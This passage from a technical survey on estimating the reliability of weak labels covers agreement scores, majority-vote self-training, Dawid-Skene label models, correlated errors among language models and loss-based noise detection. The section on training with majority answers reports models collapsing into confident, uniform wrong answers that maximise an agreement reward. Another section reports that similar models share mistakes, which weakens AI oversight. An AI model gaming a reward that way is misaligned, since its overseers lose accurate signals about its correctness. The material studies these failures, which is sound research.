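|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, Hellaswag | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.855 |
| Llama2-13B, ETHICS | 0.790 | 0.672 | 0.813 | 0.765 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.404 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.458 | 0.594 |
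| Llama3-8B, MMLU | 0.404 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 0.476 | 0.609 |

Each version of the filter beat unfiltered training in 14 of the 16 combinations, tied in one and lost in one. The same-size version lost on Hellaswag with Llama2-13B, and the full version lost on MMLU with Mistral-7B. Keeping every question and multiplying the training loss on each answer by its softmax score also usually helped, but it did worse than unfiltered training in three combinations at equal size and in two with all the data.

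These results are weaker evidence for the score than they look, because the unfiltered students trained on one answer to each original prompt, while the filtered ones also trained on reordered or paraphrased prompts. That variety may account for some of the gain. Training on a random half of the reworded data would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of filtering. Some of the largest gains were on ETHICS, where unfiltered training had left every student well below its supervisor. On GSM8K the supervisor was right only 5.8% of the time, perhaps partly because it was prompted to give the number before the explanation. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was so small there that raising Llama2-13B's accuracy from 6.2% to 6.5% increased performance gap recovered (PGR) from 0.24 to 0.43.

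Guo and Yang suggest using the method with human annotators, but they tested only models. A person who recognizes a reworded question may repeat the earlier answer from memory, so the matching answers would make them seem more certain than they were.

### The error in an agreement rate

An agreement rate from a few samples is a rough estimate of the rate the developer would get from unlimited samples. If seven of ten independent samples give the same answer, the standard error is:

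√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.14

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. The developer would need 84 samples per question to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

This error affects which labels pass a cutoff. Suppose a developer keeps labels that appear in at least seven of ten samples. An answer that the supervisor gives 60% of the time will pass by chance in 38% of cases, and one that it gives 80% of the time will fail by chance in 12%. The formula above also understates the uncertainty when all ten samples agree. It gives a standard error of zero, but an answer that the supervisor gives 74% of the time would still appear in all ten samples about 5% of the time.

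Taking the most common answer also biases its measured share upwards. If a supervisor is evenly split between two answers, one will usually appear more often by chance, and the more common answer's share of ten samples averages 0.62. To avoid this bias, the developer can choose the label from one set of samples and measure its frequency in another.

### Agreement as a filter for mathematics problems

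In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled ten chain-of-thought answers per question at a temperature of 0.6. They used the most common answer as the label and its share of the ten as the score. As they raised the minimum share for keeping a label, the remaining labels consistently became more accurate, but the students did not consistently improve. The table gives the students' PGR on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and Deepseek 7B Chat supervised Deepseek 67B.

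| Minimum agreement | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | Deepseek, GSM8K | Deepseek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.60 | −0.13 | 0.70 | not reported |

The best cutoff was 70% in three columns and 30% in the other. With Deepseek on MATH, a 70% cutoff did slightly worse than no filter. A developer without true labels couldn't have known this, and Shi and colleagues leave automatic selection of the cutoff to future work. On GSM8K, even the lenient 30% cutoff raised Llama 3's PGR from 0.07 to 0.82. Some of that gain probably came from better labels rather than the filter, since the most common of ten answers tends to be more accurate than a single answer.

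Small differences in the table mean little because the MATH test had only 500 questions and the gap between supervisor and ceiling was under ten points. Random variation in the test questions alone gives PGR a standard error of about 0.2. On the 5,000-question version of the test, Deepseek's best result fell from 1.20 to 0.99. The drops at strict cutoffs are too large to be explained by this random variation.

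Strict cutoffs hurt because agreement is highest on easy questions. As the cutoff rose, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share from counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. This is the problem with purity described earlier, and it leaves few hard questions for training the student.

Shi and colleagues recovered some of the discarded questions by having the fine-tuned student answer each one ten times, which gave a cleaner test of agreement as a score. After they filtered Llama 3's GSM8K labels at a 60% cutoff, the student's accuracy was 80.1%. Adding the student's answers to the discarded questions raised it to 81.5% when they kept only high-agreement answers, and lowered it to 78.8% when they kept all of them. Keeping only high-agreement answers also did better at the three other initial cutoffs they tried,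 though they report the best second cutoff in each case, which favours this method somewhat.

### Stable mistakes

If a supervisor has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably answer "Sydney" in all ten samples, for every paraphrase and every order of the choices. The agreement rate would then be 1.0, the entropy 0 and Guo and Yang's softmax score 1.0. A less certain supervisor that correctly answered "Canberra" would get a lower score.

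More samples do not help with such a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong majority answer. The answer that the supervisor would give most often over unlimited samples may be wrong. Or that answer may be right, but a different one happened to lead in the samples drawn. For questions with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that a single sample is correct and V the chance that the majority of m samples differs from the majority over unlimited samples. Then:

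P(label is wrong) = V if ρ > 1/2, and 1 − V if ρ < 1/2

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

As m grows, V shrinks towards 0, so the label becomes almost certainly right when ρ is above one half and almost certainly wrong when it is below. At ρ = 0.6, the majority is correct 68% of the time with five samples and 85% with 25. At ρ = 0.4, those figures are 32% and 15%. A developer sees the same agreement rates in both cases, because the supervisor's answers split 60/40 either way.

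So agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the supervisor's most common answers are right. They are often wrong on the hardest questions, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Rewording can reveal mistakes that depend on the phrasing, and comparing different models can reveal mistakes that only one of them makes, but neither reveals a false answer that every prompt and every model produces.

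### Training on majority answers

Since 2025, researchers have put agreement to a more demanding test by using it as a reward. In majority-vote self-training, a model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the label and 0 to all others. The model is both supervisor and student, and its labels change as it trains. The experiments show how training that increases agreement affects its value as evidence that a label is correct.

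In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, drawing 32 answers per problem. On two of the sets, the model matched the peak accuracy it reached when trained with true answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the reward jumped towards its maximum. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

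*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-3B was asked how to prepare a sugar solution and, in a separate question, for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model's reasoning reached the right results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but its final answer to each question was 0. All the samples agreed on 0, so both answers got the full reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why agreement rises whether or not the answers are right. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training ran to its optimum with the label held fixed, the new probability would be:

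p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer with probability 0.60 would rise to 0.80. Actual training steps move only part of the way, but repeating them pushes the probability towards 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same. This happens whether or not the answer is correct, because the formula does not include correctness. Encouraging more varied answers does not solve the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a method which treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. Such a method can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer more probable than a wrong majority answer.

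The extreme case is a model that starts with mostly wrong answers. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, the average share of samples that matched the majority answer approached 1. Label accuracy stayed near zero, and the model's accuracy eventually fell to zero. A developer who saw only the agreement rate would have concluded that the labels were improving.

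Average accuracy can also hide damage to individual labels. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, followed each problem through training. They classed 21.6% of problems as degraded, meaning the model could solve them at the start but became less accurate on them, and only 0.7% as newly learned. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, the degraded share was 53.8%, even though overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

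They also tracked the flip rate, which is how often a problem's majority answer changes from one training step to the next. In the same Llama run, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate had collapsed. Here, stable labels were much less reliable than unstable ones, the reverse of what Guo and Yang found with a fixed supervisor. Training had itself made the answers stable, so their stability no longer reflected the model's prior knowledge.

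A developer can avoid much of this by measuring agreement before training and then keeping the labels fixed. When Shafayat and colleagues used fixed majority answers from the original model, training was far more stable and reached similar accuracy. They also trained on only the third of DAPO problems with the highest majority shares, which delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. In ordinary weak-to-strong training the supervisor is already fixed. The risk returns when a developer repeatedly relabels data with the latest student, as Shi and colleagues did for up to two rounds.

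Rewording the prompt protects less consistently. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses majority answers to both the original question and a paraphrase. On three Qwen models trained on MATH, the accuracy of these answers stayed stable, while that of plain majority voting fell sharply. But when Wang, Wang and colleagues tested both methods on five models and six benchmarks, each collapsed in three of the 30 combinations.

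A student's improvement is weak evidence that majority labels are correct. He et al. selected 32 problems on which nearly all of a model's majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps of training, every label was wrong, yet the model had improved on two other mathematics tests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares the change to a model's parameters under majority labels with the change under true labels, and offers an explanation. Each training step combines the effects of many problems, so unrelated errors largely cancel out. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the change essentially intact, with an estimated cosine of about 1, but reversing the same share according to response length cut the cosine to 0.29.

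The errors in the majority labels behaved like random errors, with a cosine of 0.997, but true labels still gave a better final model. After 20 steps, the model's majority-answer accuracy on 500 MATH problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels.

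## Comparing several supervisors

When a supervisor gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a second supervisor may still disagree with it. With three or more supervisors, a developer can also estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, without any other data. The estimates are sound if the supervisors' errors are independent, but language models tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement then makes labels look more reliable than they are.

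### The Dawid-Skene model

Accurate supervisors agree often because they usually give the same answer, the right one. A supervisor that guesses agrees with the others only by chance. The statisticians Dawid and Skene built a model on this idea in 1979. In the notation of *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013), slightly adapted, it has two sets of unknown numbers:

- π_k is the share of questions whose true label is k.
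- C^s is the confusion matrix of supervisor s. Its entry C^s_kj is the probability that the supervisor answers j when the true label is k.

The model assumes that errors are independent given the truth, which means that among questions with the same true label, one supervisor's mistake does not make another's more likely.

The developer could fill in the confusion matrices by counting if they had the true labels, and could work out how probable each true label is if they had the matrices. Since they have neither, expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two calculations. As *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes, EM usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. Let q_i(k) be the current probability that question i has the true label k, and let ℓ_is be supervisor s's answer to question i.

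1. The M-step re-estimates the supervisors. π_k becomes the average of q_i(k) over all questions, and C^s_kj = Σ_i q_i(k) [ℓ_is = j] / Σ_i q_i(k), where the bracket is 1 if supervisor s answered j and 0 otherwise.
2. The E-step re-estimates the labels: q_i(k) ∝ π_k × Π_s C^s_k,ℓ_is, scaled so that the probabilities for each question add up to 1.
3. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

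The final q_i(k) is the reliability score of the label k on question i.

Suppose three supervisors answer yes-or-no questions. The true answer is yes for half of the questions, and each supervisor is as accurate on those as on the rest. All three agree on 51% of the questions. Supervisor 1 is outvoted on 11%, supervisor 2 on 15% and supervisor 3 on 23%.

| Estimated accuracy | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Supervisor 3 |
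|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with majority vote | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| After one E-step and M-step | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| After many rounds | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Majority vote overestimates the reliability of supervisors 2 and 3 because each of them helps decide the vote it is scored against. EM corrects this by giving more weight to supervisor 1.

*BayesPath* (2026) checks the model on real data, adapting it to a single AI reader that labels several views of each tissue slide. Without true labels, EM correctly identified the reader's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle. This supports the estimated matrices but doesn't test the scores of individual labels.

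The agreement data would look the same if the class names were swapped, a problem that *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) has to correct for. The data also can't show whether the supervisors beat chance, because supervisors with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as the three in the table. The developer therefore has to assume that most supervisors beat chance. The algorithm in *SkillAggregation* (2024) builds this in by starting every accuracy at a random value between 0.5 and 1.

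Two supervisors are also too few to estimate reliability from votes alone. With yes-or-no labels, there are five unknowns, but the votes supply only three independent frequencies. With three supervisors, there are seven of each. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid-Skene to only two language models, but starts EM from 400 human labels.

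### The three-supervisor calculation

In the simple yes-or-no case, the developer can find the accuracies without EM. Two supervisors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their agreement rate is:

A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a supervisor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The equation then becomes 2A₁₂ − 1 = a₁a₂. A third supervisor adds two more equations of the same form, and together they give:

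a₁ = √[(2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)]

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces FlyingSquid, a labelling system based on this calculation. With more than three supervisors, FlyingSquid repeats the calculation on many trios and takes the mean or median of the results.

The supervisors in the example agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
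| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For supervisor 1, a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for supervisor 2 and 70% for supervisor 3. The result is sensitive to small errors in the agreement rates. With 1,000 questions, the 62% agreement rate between supervisors 2 and 3 has a standard error of 1.5 points. If that rate had been measured as 60%, supervisor 1's estimated accuracy would have been 94%.

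Now suppose supervisor 1 answers yes to a question and the other two answer no. If the truth is yes, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. Both answers are equally common, so:

P(yes) = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056) = 0.49

A majority vote would choose "no", and counting votes would give that label a score of two thirds, although its actual chance of being right is 51%.

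### What happens when errors are dependent

Suppose instead that the two dissenters are copies of each other, each 80% accurate. Their two votes contain no more information than one, so the correct calculation counts them once:

P(yes) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

A developer who counts both as independent gets 0.36 and prefers the wrong answer.

This developer at least has the right accuracies. Estimating them from agreement gives a worse result. The copies agree with each other on every question and with supervisor 1 on 74%, so the three-supervisor calculation estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and supervisor 1's at 74%, and P(yes) falls to 0. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case with ten label sources. Five are identical and right half the time, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence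 estimates the identical sources' accuracy at 100% and the independent sources' at 50%, because taking the identical sources' answer as the truth explains the most agreement.

This can also happen with supervisors that aren't copies of each other, because hard questions make everyone's errors more likely at once and the basic Dawid-Skene model ignores differences in difficulty. Suppose three supervisors are each right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each is 75% accurate overall, but each pair agrees on 70.5% of the questions, so the calculation estimates their accuracy at 82%. It then gives unanimous labels a 0.99 probability of being correct, although only 92% of them are.

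### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
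| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But shared mistakes mislead a developer who relies on agreement, whatever causes them. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

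Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which also uses the probabilities that models give to each option:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement between two models is how much they would agree if they were independent but still put the same probability on the correct answers. Computing it therefore requires true labels. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

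Goel and colleagues also measured similarity between supervisor and student in weak-to-strong training, using 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students gained less when the two models were more alike, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the models weakened the correlation to −0.35. The supervisors also had information that the students lacked. When the supervisor got a test question right and a student trained on true labels got it wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42% of the time. A developer who treats the strong model as one more supervisor should therefore not assume that the weak model is wrong whenever they disagree.

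On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so the important quantity is how often both supervisors are wrong on the same question. It depends on their error rates, e₁ and e₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √[e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)]

If two supervisors each label a binary task with 80% accuracy, both are wrong on 4% of examples when their errors are independent, and on about 10% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.39. Among the examples they agree on, the share labeled correctly falls from 94% to 87%.

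A correlation of 0.39 is realistic. It is the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli converted the correlation into an effective number of independent votes, for n judges:

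n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more judges with a correlation of 0.39 cannot raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Using different prompts hardly changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. Unanimous labels from independent judges would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time. When at least one judge dissented, the majority label was correct 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but used alone as a score, it has an AUROC of only about 0.65. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the true label here is the most common human answer. On RewardBench, which consists of pairs of chatbot responses with a definite correct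 choice, the effective number of votes was 2.0.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs were all from different families. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. They read the judgements either from the models' answers or with probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy mattered more than family because lowering the correlation affects only the second term of the formula, while a less accurate partner raises the first.

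Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without true labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. After correcting for the models' bias towards saying yes, the researchers found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The contradictions alone showed that at least 11% were false. The check misses a shared error when the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a model trained to be consistent can pass it and still be wrong.

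Agreement gives every unanimous label the same score, but the supervisors' confidence can help rank these labels. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by the probes' confidence and reached an AUROC of 0.77 for distinguishing true claims from false ones. However, the probes were trained on labelled claims.

### Label models that allow for dependence

A label model estimates the quality of several label sources from their votes and produces a probability for each label. Dawid-Skene is one, and later systems drop its assumption of independence. Ratner and colleagues designed Snorkel for labelling functions, which are short programs that vote on an example or abstain. One such function might label a sentence as describing a drug's side effect if the word "causes" stands between the drug and the disease. Snorkel gives every possible combination of votes and true labels a probability:

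P(votes, truth) ∝ exp(Σ weight × feature)

Some features in Snorkel's model record whether a labeling function voted and whether its vote matches the true label. Others record whether two particular functions gave the same vote. The weights on these pairwise features let the model attribute agreement to a dependence between the two functions rather than to both votes being correct. Snorkel chooses the weights that maximize the probability of the observed votes, summing over the unknown true labels.

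The developer must decide which pairs of functions to link. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) presents a method for finding these pairs from the votes alone, and Snorkel uses it. With 100 functions and 10,000 examples, selecting the pairs took 15 seconds. A threshold controls how many pairs the method links. Ratner and colleagues lower it until the number of links starts to rise steeply, because more links can cause overfitting. They also pooled 125 functions that different people had written to find married couples in news text. With the links modelled, the pooled functions reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best set written by one person.

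Estimating accuracies improved on majority vote by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points in five applications, even without links. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties, because the comparison counts each tie as an error for majority vote. The gain is small when functions rarely vote on the same example, because there are few conflicts to resolve. It also shrinks when there are many independent functions, because majority vote is already accurate.

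Labelling functions often depend on each other in small groups, for instance because two of them search for similar words. Language models are harder to divide into such groups, since nearly every pair shares errors. FlyingSquid allows some sources to depend on each other, but its basic calculation needs trios that are independent given the true label, and a panel of language models may not contain one. Comparing supervisors cannot reveal a misconception they all share, because their disagreements show only how their errors differ, as Li and Cai point out.

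Kohli tested whether ordinary Dawid-Skene could combine the nine judges' labels more accurately than majority vote. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on the original sentence pairs (MNLI), two related datasets and RewardBench.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
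| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gained at most 0.2 points over majority vote. The best single judge did best on three of the four datasets, but a developer would need true labels to identify it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of exam questions, and the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

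### Ensembles in weak-to-strong training

Researchers have used several weak supervisors to train one strong student, mostly with a fixed weight for each supervisor instead of a separate estimate for each label. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), Agrawal, Ding and colleagues create the supervisors one after another from the same small pretrained model. They train each new one mainly on the tokens that its predecessors got wrong in a set of labelled, usually easy, questions. If e is the new supervisor's error rate on those tokens, with harder tokens counting for more, and e₀ is the error rate of the pretrained model, its weight is:

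α = ln((1 − e)/e) − ln((1 − e₀)/e₀)

With e₀ at 60%, a supervisor with 30% error gets a weight of 1.25 and one with 50% error gets 0.41. To label a new question, the system adds up the supervisors' weighted probabilities for each token and samples from the total. The table gives accuracy on hard questions for supervisors with 3 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion, which also trained on the labelled easy questions.

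| Dataset | One supervisor | Ensemble | Student of one | Student of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 |
| Quartz (qualitative reasoning) | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 33.0 | 37.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 |

The ensemble's labels were more accurate on average, and the students improved. These results don't show whether the weights work as reliability scores. A supervisor's weight is the same for all its labels and comes from easy questions, so it can't reflect which kinds of hard question that supervisor gets wrong.

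Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, come closer to scoring each label. They also fix a weight for each supervisor in advance, but they train the student to output a positive number α_k for every possible answer k. The student's probability for an answer is α_k divided by the sum of all the α values, and a larger sum means more evidence. The student can therefore distinguish a question on which the supervisors conflict from one it has learned little about. They tested the method on a yes-or-no version of the science questions in SciQ, where they measured the student's accuracy but did not check whether low evidence identified wrong weak labels.

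| Method | Three supervisors | Five supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all labels, fixed weights | 83.1 | 85.3 |
| FlyingSquid labels | 82.5 | 85.5 |
| Bayesian method | 85.0 | 86.6 |

The best student with a single supervisor reached 84.3%, and a student trained on true labels reached 89.8%. All these students except the one trained on true labels also trained partly on their own predictions. Without this self-training, the three ways of combining five supervisors gave 83.1% or 83.2%, no better than the best single supervisor. The Bayesian method's advantage therefore seems to depend on self-training as well as on comparing supervisors.

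The supervisors agreed with each other on about 75% of the test questions. They were right about 71% of the time, so they would have agreed on only 59% if their errors were independent. The difference implies an error correlation of about 0.39, the same as among Kohli's much larger models. At that correlation, the five supervisors are worth about two independent ones. Cui and colleagues took the 75% agreement as a sign that the supervisors' mistakes differ. Applied to that agreement, the three-supervisor calculation would also have given an accuracy of 85% instead of 71%.

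*DC-W2S*, a later paper, scores each label directly. Several labellers mark a reasoning step as correct (1) or incorrect (0), the majority mark becomes the label, and the agreement score is 1 minus the variance of the marks. With five labellers, a four-to-one split scores 0.84 and a three-to-two split scores 0.76, regardless of which labellers dissent. Some of the labellers are the same kind of language-model judge with different background information in the prompt, so they are likely to share errors. The method also uses agreement on similar steps, and its theoretical analysis assumes the resulting reliability values are calibrated.

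Better estimates of each supervisor's accuracy would not be enough to decide how much weight to give it in training. Li and Cai prove that, for students trained by linear methods, the weights that minimize the error of the combined labels can be far from the best weights for the student. A supervisor may make large errors of a kind that the student would filter out. Weighting by accuracy would give almost no weight to such a supervisor, even though the student would learn most from it.

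## Watching the strong student's loss during training

A developer who trains a strong student on weak labels can record its loss on each label with almost no extra computation. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives to the weak label, so it is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Early in training, a high loss means the label conflicts with what the student has learned from other labels or from its pretraining, and such labels are more often wrong. The loss becomes less informative as training continues, because the student can memorize wrong labels too.

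### Why wrong labels take longer to learn

Suppose a few photographs of birds carry the label "dog". Training on one of them raises the probability of "dog" for that image, but training on correctly labelled birds raises the probability of "bird" for every image that looks like them, including the mislabelled ones. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain why the loss on a wrong label stays high at first. The network can lower that loss only by learning details that distinguish the mislabelled images from other birds.

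*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Several standard image classifiers still fitted the training labels perfectly or almost perfectly, although their accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing. So a low loss at the end of training is no evidence that a label is correct.

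Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, showed that the order in which a network learns examples is more informative. They trained a small network for one pass through the data from 100 different starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others wrongly in almost every run, while on random data the examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as it memorized the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed this memorization with little harm to learning from real labels.

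### Small-loss selection

The simplest way to use this pattern is to train only on the labels with the smallest losses. But a network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If a wrong label is selected once, training on it lowers its loss, which makes it more likely to be selected again.

Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Co-teaching*, reduces this problem with two networks that start from different random parameters. For each small batch of examples:

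1. Both networks compute their loss on every label.
2. Each network selects the share R of labels on which its own loss is smallest.
3. Each network trains on the labels that the other one selected.

The share depends on the epoch T:

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/T_k, 1)

Here τ is the share of labels eventually dropped, and T_k is the number of epochs over which the dropped share rises to τ, usually 10. With τ = 0.2, the networks keep 90% of the labels at epoch 5 and 80% from epoch 10 onwards. They keep nearly all the labels at the start because they have not yet memorized the wrong ones.

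The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, each class's wrong labels all name the same other class.

| Wrong labels | No selection | One network (MentorNet) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| 50%, random | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| 45%, one other class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

The second network helps most in the last row. However, Han and colleagues set τ to the true error rate, which a developer using weak labels would have to estimate. On handwritten digits with errors like those in the last row, accuracy was 66.7% with τ at half the true rate, 87.6% at the true rate, 97.9% at 1.25 times the true rate, and 69.5% at 1.5 times.

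### Turning losses into probabilities

Small-loss selection produces a ranking. A mixture model can turn the losses into estimated probabilities by treating them as coming from two overlapping groups, one of correct labels and one of wrong labels:

P(correct | loss) = λ_c f_c(loss) / [λ_c f_c(loss) + λ_w f_w(loss)]

The λ values are the sizes of the groups, and f_c and f_w describe the distribution of losses in each group. The developer estimates all of these from the losses with expectation-maximization, as in the Dawid-Skene model.

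Suppose the fitted groups are normal distributions. Correct labels make up 75% of the pool, with a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Wrong labels have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A label with a loss of 0.4 then has a 0.99 probability of being correct, and one with a loss of 0.8 has a probability of 0.47.

*Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) rescales the losses to between 0 and 1 and fits a mixture of beta distributions to them. Beta distributions can concentrate near zero, as the losses of correct labels do. On CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, this raised AUROC by about 5 points compared with using normal distributions. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) applies the same mixture to text.

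*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses a mixture of normal distributions because the beta mixture failed when errors depended on the class. It also trains two networks, each of which fits a mixture to divide the data for the other. Even so, after ten epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, most losses were close to zero and the mixture could not separate correct labels from incorrect ones. Penalizing confident predictions during those epochs spread the losses out.

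A mixture model will also find two groups when the real difference is between easy and hard examples. Pleiss and colleagues ran Arazo's method on the original CIFAR-10, where nearly all labels are correct. It flagged 15.5% of the labels as wrong, and the trained network's test error was 10.0%, compared with 8.1% for ordinary training.

### Following each label over several epochs

The loss at any one moment is an unsteady guide, so several scores use a label's whole history. One is the area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss and colleagues introduced. The margin is the logit of the assigned label minus the highest logit among the other classes, and AUM is its average over T epochs:

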